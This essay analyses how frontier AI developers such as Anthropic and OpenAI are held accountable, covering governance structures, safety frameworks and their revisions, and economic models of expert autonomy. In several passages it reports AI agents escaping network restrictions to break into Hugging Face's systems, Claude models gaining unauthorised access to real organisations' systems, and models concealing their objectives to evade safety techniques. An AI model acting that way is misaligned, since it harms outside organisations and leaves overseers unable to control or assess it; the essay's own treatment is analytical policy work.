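# Autonomy and public accountability of frontier AI developers

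## Who frontier AI developers answer to

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They are businesses rather than public bodies, but their decisions affect people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

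The people who know most about frontier AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them. This is a reason to leave technical judgement with the developers, but also a reason for worry, because the same companies earn money when that judgement favours going ahead. Whether a developer can keep its own judgement while answering to somebody else depends a good deal on what "answering" means.

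### Accountability and answerability

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration research. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relation between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition fits a company equally well. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not own the actor or have appointed it.

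Scholars usually break the accountability relation into three steps, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives the standard version. The actor explains what it did and why, the forum asks questions and judges the answers, and the actor may then face consequences, good or bad.

The last step is disputed because some scholars would count explanation and debate as enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the forum need not actually punish anyone, but it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, or the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish but still get people redress. Consequences can include a fine, a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto over the actor's decision. The forum can also leave the consequence to somebody else, as when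 auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Without that last step, the actor is only answerable, meaning it has to explain itself but faces no consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same distinction when they propose that AI companies attach a named person to every consequential decision. They argue that a record of who decided makes someone answerable, but that naming the person serves no real purpose if the record can't change anything.

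Several practices that are treated as accountability do not meet this definition. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which gives forums information but does not oblige the company to answer to any of them. Public consultation does not create that obligation either. In September 2026 Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. This gave the public a chance to influence the rules beforehand, which may be valuable, but no power to make Microsoft justify its conduct afterwards.

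Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used Bovens's conditions to rate six ways of governing AI. The US Food and Drug Administration's control of medical devices that use AI rated highly on accountability because manufacturers submit evidence before they sell, advisory committees question it in public, and the agency can recall a product. Software that helps judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend rated lower, largely because trade secrecy blocks the explanation that the rest of accountability depends on. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers have the weakest institutional design of the six, yet they are the arrangement in operation for the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and another analyst might change some of them slightly, but there would still be a difference between an agency that can recall a product and a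 promise that a company wrote for itself.

### Research autonomy and insulation

Research autonomy is the freedom to use one's own expert judgement to decide what to study, conclude and publish, and when a system is safe enough. Insulation is protection from having to answer to anyone. Companies that defend research autonomy can end up defending insulation, so an example helps to distinguish the two.

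Suppose two developers each decide, without instructions from anyone, that a new model is safe to release. The first must give its test results, including the bad ones, to outside experts who can question them. The second only announces that its model passed. Only the second is insulated from outside scrutiny. Disclosure takes the first developer some time and may embarrass it, but the developer still makes its own judgment about safety.

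A developer can be accountable to an outside body and still keep most of its autonomy if the consequences come after its decisions, as with a fine for concealing test results. Duties to disclose and penalties for careless or false statements therefore leave its research autonomy largely intact. A power to stop training or release reduces that autonomy. An outside body that can block a release takes over part of the judgement about when a system is safe enough, whatever freedom the developer keeps over its research. Much of the dispute is about whether this loss of autonomy is worthwhile.

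### The decisions at stake

Developers decide what to research, and some of those decisions matter to everybody, such as whether to have AI systems build their successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

Frontier AI developers decide what to publish, including what they find out about their own failures. After OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Outsiders depended on Anthropic to look for these incidents and disclose them.

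Frontier AI developers decide when to train a model and when to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release, which gets the attention, may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The result is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people have handled a decision that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what or whom to ask about it.

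Finally, developers decide whom to serve. That covers which countries, industries and armed forces may use a model, and for which purposes.

### The forums and their powers

Securities law requires a listed company to publish information that shareholders can see, chiefly its accounts and known risks. Shareholders can sell, sue and, in principle, vote. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little say. As Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. The ordinary shares carry the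 remaining 49.9%, and the founders own some of those too, so the public has less than 49.9%. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a vote. But if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary votes, and the special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

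Unequal voting rights are common among newly public companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Public shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price hurts founders who own stock and companies that need to raise more money. But this can happen without anyone having asked the founders or the company for an explanation.

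Boards can dismiss executives, question them in private, and demand internal documents. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints all the directors and can halt a model's release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

Regulators can demand any information the law entitles them to, and can fine a company or forbid a practice, but only within their own jurisdiction. They have the most leverage when a company needs their consent. OpenAI, for example, completed its restructuring in October 2025 only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, credits their reviews with strengthening its governance. Courts get involved later, once someone with the right to sue does so, and can order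 a company to hand over documents and pay money. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards, but this advantage is smaller where legislators have not yet written those standards.

A government ministry that buys a model sees how it performs in the ministry's own work and whatever else the contract lets it see, and it can cancel. But Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which includes steering someone with orders or money without asking for reasons. A government that cancels a contract because it dislikes a developer's policy has exercised control. It has also held the developer to account only if it asked for a justification and weighed the answer. Governments are also compromised as judges of developers because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, they regulate companies on which their own operations depend.

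Independent evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models or review a developer's safety claims, see only what the developer lets them see. Their access may soon grow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised them permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to the same. More access improves developers' explanations and evaluators' questioning, but it does not let evaluators impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop".

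Staff are often the first to see a problem, though they may not recognise it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Employees can object, refuse, resign and speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed and said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning making it pursue the aims its developers intend. AI researchers have no equivalent of the disciplinary tribunals in which doctors judge the conduct of their peers, so the effect of a colleague's warning depends on how seriously managers or newspapers take it.

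The public sees the products, the press coverage and whatever the company publishes. People can stop buying the products or complain to their elected representatives. Bovens doubts that such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the public often has no way to pass judgement and impose consequences. The public mostly influences the company through the other forums.

These forums also make different demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An evaluator may fault a developer for releasing a model too early when an investor thinks the same release came too late. Investment creates strong pressure to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argue that capital on this scale is a bet on speed. More accountability to investors could therefore leave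 a developer less room to be careful.

### Legal form and control

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file before selling shares to the public, states its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The table compares the two companies with their main American rivals.

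| Developer | Legal form in late 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes |
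| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, who has long held most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk |

The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

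Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, argues that hardly anyone can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. Shareholders may sue if they think the board has neglected the public benefit, but contractors, neighbours and others whom the company affects have no practical remedy. Marquis calls the shareholders' right to sue hollow, because the harms from AI tend to fall on people who own no shares. A public benefit corporation must also report on its public benefit every two years, but the law does not require it to publish the report, set measurable targets or obtain an outside assessment.

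Marquis wrote the opinion article some months before OpenAI's restructuring and more than a year before Anthropic's listing, and both events added some accountability. Anthropic must now make regular public disclosures to investors. A charity controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. But neither change lets the people affected by a developer's decisions enforce the directors' duty to balance their interests against those of shareholders. The public benefit corporation form does more to protect a developer's judgement from its investors than to make that judgement answerable to anyone else. Directors can spend money on safety, or hold a model back, and defend the choice to shareholders as part of their legal duty.

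### Four views

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should have the final say. Some would leave it with the developers, arguing that outsiders know too little to overrule them well and may have bad motives for trying. Others would rely on competition, investors and courts to penalize developers who judge badly. Others would give the final decision to governments and their agencies, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Still others trust independent reviewers, working for neither the company nor the state, to examine the evidence and report on it.

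## The case for protecting developers' own judgement

The case for leaving decisions with developers starts with their researchers' knowledge, only part of which is written down. The people training a model know which results surprised them, which tests they trust and which ideas have already failed. An official who overrules them has to work from the written part. The argument is much older than frontier AI, and its best-known version comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

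### Why central direction wastes knowledge

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. They work fastest on one shared puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. If they divided the pieces and worked alone, few pieces would fit together, and if each had a full copy of the puzzle, the group would do little better than its best member. Nobody plans the result of the shared work, and whoever is best placed to take each step takes it. If a supervisor told the helpers where to put their pieces, the group would be limited to the steps that one person could see.

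Scientists coordinate in much the same way, by reading each other's published results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Polanyi thought that an authority directing them from the centre would bring progress "virtually to a standstill", partly because nobody can tell in advance where research will lead. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither Polanyi nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on a BBC panel programme.

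Polanyi also cited an attempt to plan science. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Sir Charles Darwin, who had signed the request, called the resulting lists "rather disappointing". One recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned this to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there. Polanyi argued that if the Royal Society could not plan science from the centre, nobody could. However, this single episode shows that a weak committee achieved little, not that planning is impossible.

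In Polanyi's account, scientists still have to satisfy the referees, editors and appointment committees who decide whose work counts, and he wanted these judges to be strict. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements form a common standard. The authority lies "between scientists, not above them". In the terms used earlier, Polanyi defended research autonomy but did not want to insulate researchers from each other.

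Polanyi's argument against steering science is harder for a frontier developer to use, because he explicitly set aside industrial and government laboratories. The system of coordination he described also depends on publication, and a company that keeps its training methods secret withholds its contribution. The atomic bomb is an awkward example too, since a government project with a single goal built it. Polanyi also accepted that a society might decide to stop a branch of science: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His argument is therefore a good one against a ministry that sets AI researchers' agenda, but it has much less force against an agency that can block the release of a product.

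### When a shielded expert does better

An expert's knowledge doesn't help the public if the expert uses it for other ends. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole model officials who may or may not use their knowledge in the public's interest. They ask when the public should decide for itself, when it should leave the decision to an official who needs re-election, and when it should leave it to one who does not, such as a judge with a permanent post.

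Each of two rounds offers a choice between two options, one of which is right for the public. The public favours one option, and that option is right with probability p, where p is at least one half. The expert knows which option is right but shares the public's aims only with probability π. An expert with different aims prefers the wrong option.

A shielded expert follows their own preference in both rounds and is therefore right with probability π each time. Another expert must win reappointment after the first round and cares more about keeping the post than about making the decision they prefer. If the public cannot yet tell how the first decision turned out, this expert picks the popular option whatever they know, and is right with probability p. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. In the second round the expert no longer faces reappointment, follows their own preference, and is right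 with probability π. The expected number of correct decisions over the two rounds is therefore 2p if the public decides, 2π if the expert is shielded and p + π if the expert panders.

| | Public decides | Shielded expert | Expert who panders | Accountable expert, results known soon enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.8, p = 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| π = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

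Shielding the expert from reappointment works best when the expert is fairly trustworthy and the public's judgement is little better than chance, because making the expert seek reappointment then wastes the expert's knowledge. When the public already has a good idea of the answer and the expert's aims are doubtful, the public should decide for itself. If feedback is slow and an accountable expert badly wants to stay in the post, the expert follows public opinion to keep it. The result is always halfway between those of the other two arrangements, so accountability is never the best choice under these conditions.

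The last column covers the case where the results of the first decision may come out before reappointment. The expert then has a reason to choose the option that will look right later, even if they would have preferred the other. The first decision is certain to be correct and the second is correct with probability π, so the expected number of correct decisions is 1 + π. This is better than shielding unless the expert was perfectly trustworthy to begin with. It is not always better than letting the public decide, as the second row shows.

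This works only if the value of the post to the expert, multiplied by the chance that the public learns the result in time, exceeds the value of getting their own way in the first round. If the post is worth three times as much as getting their own way, a chance of more than one in three is enough.

Pandering also disappears if the expert doesn't much mind losing the post. The expert then decides as a shielded one would, but the public can learn something from the decision and replace experts who seem to have other aims. Without any feedback on results, this gives 1.63 correct decisions in the first example and 1.39 in the second, both somewhat better than shielding. So the case for shielding holds only when the expert is more reliable than public opinion, would pander to keep the post, and makes mistakes that take a long time to show.

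Maskin and Tirole add a reason that applies especially to technical subjects. Finding the right answer takes effort, and an expert who needs reappointment has less reason to make that effort. An expert who guesses gets their preferred outcome with probability p, so investigating helps only the rest of the time. A shielded expert will investigate if (1 − p)G > c, where G is their gain from getting that outcome and c is the effort of investigating. An expert who needs reappointment could lose the post by acting on an unpopular finding, and can follow public opinion without doing any research. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials.

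Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected officials should take the most important decisions, because an official facing a momentous choice cares more about the outcome than about keeping the post, and the public can then judge the official by that choice. They would also give unaccountable officials less discretion than accountable ones. Whether to release a very capable AI model is both a technical decision and an important one, so their conclusions about technical and important decisions conflict in this case.

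Some features of AI fit the case for shielding well. Most voters know little about how to test an AI model, so p is probably low for many technical questions, and it may take years to find out whether a training method was sound. If the harm is catastrophic and irreversible, the public would learn the result too late to use it. But unlike a judge, whose salary does not depend on the verdict, a developer earns money by releasing models, so it has a reason to prefer release even when the public would be better off waiting. In the theoretical model's terms, this lowers π. The developer is also most tempted to please its investors and customers, who can withdraw their money, rather than voters. The argument therefore supports protecting the researchers who judge a model's safety from commercial pressure at least as much as protecting their company from the government. Nobody has measured π or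 p for any AI decision, so the theoretical model identifies relevant factors but does not settle whether developers should be shielded.

### Scientists and the firms that employ them

A developer's judgement can differ from its scientists', since managers decide what people in a company work on. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) works out when scientists should keep control of their research and when a firm should direct it.

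In their model, a product requires a series of research stages, all of which must succeed. At each stage, scientists can do the practical work that would move the project forward, or something else that interests them more. University scientists decide for themselves, and choose the practical work with probability α. Scientists at a firm do what the manager tells them, which is always the practical work, but they want higher pay for giving up that freedom.

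If practical work succeeds with probability p (a different p from the one in the previous model), direction raises the chance of success from αp to p. With one scientist per stage, a firm therefore does better than a university when

(1 − α)pV > w<sub>p</sub> − w<sub>a</sub>

where V is the value of success at that stage, w<sub>p</sub> is the wage in the private sector and w<sub>a</sub> the wage in academia. The left side is what direction adds, and the right side is what it costs. Scientists demand extra pay in proportion to how often they expect to do work they dislike, so the wage gap equals (1 − α)z, where z is the money that would make up for doing the disliked work. The condition then shortens to pV > z.

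Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that needs ten stages of research and will be worth $10 billion if all ten succeed. Success at the last stage is worth the full $10 billion, but success at the first is worth only about $10 million, because the nine remaining stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding. A scientist costs $200,000 a year at a firm and $100,000 at a university. Suppose scientists free to choose would do the practical work half the time, and that it succeeds half the time at both stages. Directing them to do it then adds a quarter of the value of success, which is $2.5 billion at the last stage and $2.5 million at the first. The extra $100,000 per scientist hardly matters at the last stage, but at the first, direction stops being worthwhile if the work takes more than 25 scientists for a year.

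The general result is that researchers should have freedom in the early stages and direction in the later ones, never the reverse. Moving research into a firm too soon can also make it less likely to succeed, because a firm paying higher wages hires fewer people. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the project has a 7.8% chance of success if universities do the first three stages, but only 4.4% if a firm takes over after the first. The example favours universities by setting academic wages at zero. But the wage gap is real, and Aghion and colleagues cite Stern's comparison of job offers to new biology PhDs, which suggested that jobs without research freedom pay roughly 20–30% more.

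Some firms do give their scientists freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But the managers in their model take more control as a project gets closer to paying off, and they cannot credibly promise not to. If frontier developers behave the same way, their scientists will have the least say shortly before a model's release, when a safety researcher's objection would be most useful. In Aghion and colleagues' model, firms also abandon promising basic research that doesn't pay at private-sector wages, which is a worry for any safety research that won't lead to a product.

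V is only the value of the product, with nothing subtracted for harm to other people. We can therefore use the model to work out when directing scientists is efficient, but not whether a company should release what they make.

### What developers offer in place of outside control

Developers back their requests for trust by publishing safety frameworks, which are rules about which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

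The original policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company defined the nearer levels in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined until it knew more. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, says these rules pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards it had planned for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons.

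A framework of this kind appeals to people who distrust both governments and companies, because the developer writes the rule before it knows how much money a particular model will make, and the experts can keep the rule up to date. In 2023 language models were mostly chatbots. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, so a law written for chatbots would have suited them poorly.

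Developers also see new dangers first, and can act before a dangerous capability spreads. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, considers this a serious argument but objects that it can produce "authority without consequence". A developer knows its model but not the rules and obligations of the hospital or bank that uses it, and it doesn't bear all the consequences when something goes wrong there. Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, would leave developers with strong control over which capabilities they release and give the organisations that use the models the final say over particular actions. This helps the hospital and the bank, but it gives no say to people who deal with neither the developer nor its customers, and who would also suffer in a catastrophe.

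### Evidence of self-restraint

Some of the best recent evidence that developers can restrain themselves comes from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of the company, reports that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work when Astra, a model then in development, approached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI also announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

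The chair of the OpenAI nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

The companies gave something up when they made these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence than promises. They show that a safety committee can delay a release at a company under heavy pressure to ship. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do when safety and profit really conflict. Not For Private Gain notes that it lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers, and the August slowdown came four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Before the break-in the company had been less careful. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity by the agents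 to a test under way, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The harder case would be a model that customers love, that rivals are about to match, and that fails a test of debatable importance. Outsiders would probably not hear about that case unless the company chose to tell them, so they cannot count the times a developer faced it and went ahead.

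### Who can change the rules

The main objection to safety frameworks is that companies can rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, says the revision "quietly gutted" the policy's central safeguard, the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published a long explanation the same day, but the revision did remove the commitment.

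In its place Anthropic now publishes a list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list on its own, but it has promised to follow it when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The new policy also requires a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

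Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. The capability thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived before the results. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

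The most important argument for autonomy is about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may well be true, but the policy also says that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage, based on a forecast of what its competitors would do. Any developer can make the same forecast, and if they all do, each has a reason to go ahead because it expects the others to.

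Critics and defenders disagree about what the old policy had promised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also thinks that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it adds that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies respond.

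GovAI's point is sound, but it defends the content of the revision, and the objection is about who had the power to make it. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep does give false comfort, and a company that keeps a bad rule only because it is written down may waste effort that would have done more good elsewhere. Still, someone who chose to work for Anthropic, or to support it politically, because of the old commitment could complain about the change but could not stop it or obtain a remedy.

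Smaller revisions raise the same problem. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of them, which lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, counting the latest policy. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and an outside regulator might have agreed to them, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it first.

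Anthropic has since accepted some limits. A revision in April 2026 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also says it will try not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to meet them. The risk reports make the company more answerable because it must explain its reasoning in them and describe any gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry, though it still decides what to do about that gap.

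OpenAI's case is different because it has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contains the company's own rules for deciding when a model is safe. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a Californian law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
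|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | The rules apply | The rules mostly concern models released to outsiders |

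OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the second framework, so it risks less by breaking the stricter promises in the first. Not For Private Gain cites this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to those promises. A more charitable reading is that a company's lawyers will put as little as possible into any document that carries penalties. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document. But the charitable reading weakens the idea that developers' voluntary rules can gradually turn into law, because the rules may become weaker in the process.

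The Preparedness Framework was also out of date when OpenAI needed it. OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year and add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then classed Astra as having critical hacking ability without having updated the framework. OpenAI responded in its August announcement by promising to revise the framework to match the new safeguards.

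Governments also write rules late and revise them under pressure, as a defender of autonomy can point out, but a legislature usually has to change a law in public and by a vote, and the people who want the change are not supposed to be the only ones voting. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in its own policy, which says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

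## The case for competition, investors and courts

A developer that can rewrite its own safety rules still does not control its rivals, customers, investors or judges. Some people think pressure from these groups disciplines developers better than a government agency with power over AI would, and that political control is the greater danger. They expect bad judgement to cost a company money and the loss to improve its judgement, so they do not ask the public to trust developers.

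### The fear of political control

Adam Thierer sets out much of this view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees the market as a way of finding out which ideas and business models work, through constant turnover among firms that try different ones. Polanyi made a similar argument about science, but with fellow scientists rather than customers as the judges. Thierer expects competition and innovation to suffer when officials take over and have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop.

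Government ownership of AI companies was under discussion when Thierer was writing in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a 50% public stake in the large AI companies, and senior Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking equity or part of the profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft", and rejects both, partly because of the risk to free speech. Many people use AI models to write and look things up, so a government that part-owned the companies could influence what people read.

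This argument makes a good case against state ownership of AI companies. It is weaker against an agency that only tests models for a few dangerous abilities, because such an agency does not need to pick winning firms. A defender of markets could answer that an agency's powers tend to grow, and that officials who can block a release can use that power against a company they dislike. But Thierer does not reject all regulation, and prefers broad-based taxes or "generally applicable regulations", meaning rules not specific to AI. Much therefore depends on how well ordinary securities, consumer and competition law can be applied to frontier developers.

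### Rivals and customers

Customers can react much faster than regulators. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers poor growth by the company's standards. Mowshowitz thinks this is largely because users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, while others attribute it to the season.

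Those users were judging faults they could notice. A programmer can tell in an afternoon that a model writes bad code, but not that it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Customers also have no say over what happens inside a company. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from OpenAI's internal tests, so nobody's choice of product could have prevented it. Nearly three months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, ChatGPT still had almost half of the American market, according to state lawsuits described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That does not prove customers ignored the break-in, since OpenAI's share might otherwise have been higher.

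A business also finds it harder to leave a developer once it has built on that developer's models. More than a million organisations run on OpenAI's technology, according to the newsletter writer dornamoini in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, and a roughly 12-hour outage in June 2025 broke many customer-service tools that companies had built with it.

### What investors get to see

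Investors need information to discipline a company, and a stock market listing gives them much more of it. A listed American company must publish audited accounts, its important contracts, its executives' pay, its dealings with insiders and the main risks to its business. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of its filing in June 2026, and the prospectus became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages on risks out of roughly 300.

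Some of these risks are ordinary, such as competition and regulation, but Anthropic also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. Anthropic adds that its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

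Anthropic had said much of this before, but a prospectus changes the legal position. The State of AI, a website, argues that talk of existential risk used to have little downside for the company and even helped its brand, whereas a risk factor is a formal statement to prospective investors, for which the company is legally liable. This gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to warn about everything, because an investor who has read about a danger will struggle to claim that the company hid it.

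Investors cannot learn from warnings of this kind how well the company is dealing with the danger. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Securities regulators do not check the claims about safety either. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

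Investors may also oppose safeguards that reduce their returns. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to look for safety incidents in the filing, which is useful scrutiny, but also to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit income from the most capable models. Shareholders who want more caution have limited means of getting it at Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the votes. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, describes a legal change in Texas, where Musk had moved SpaceX, that lets companies block lawsuits by all but very large shareholders.

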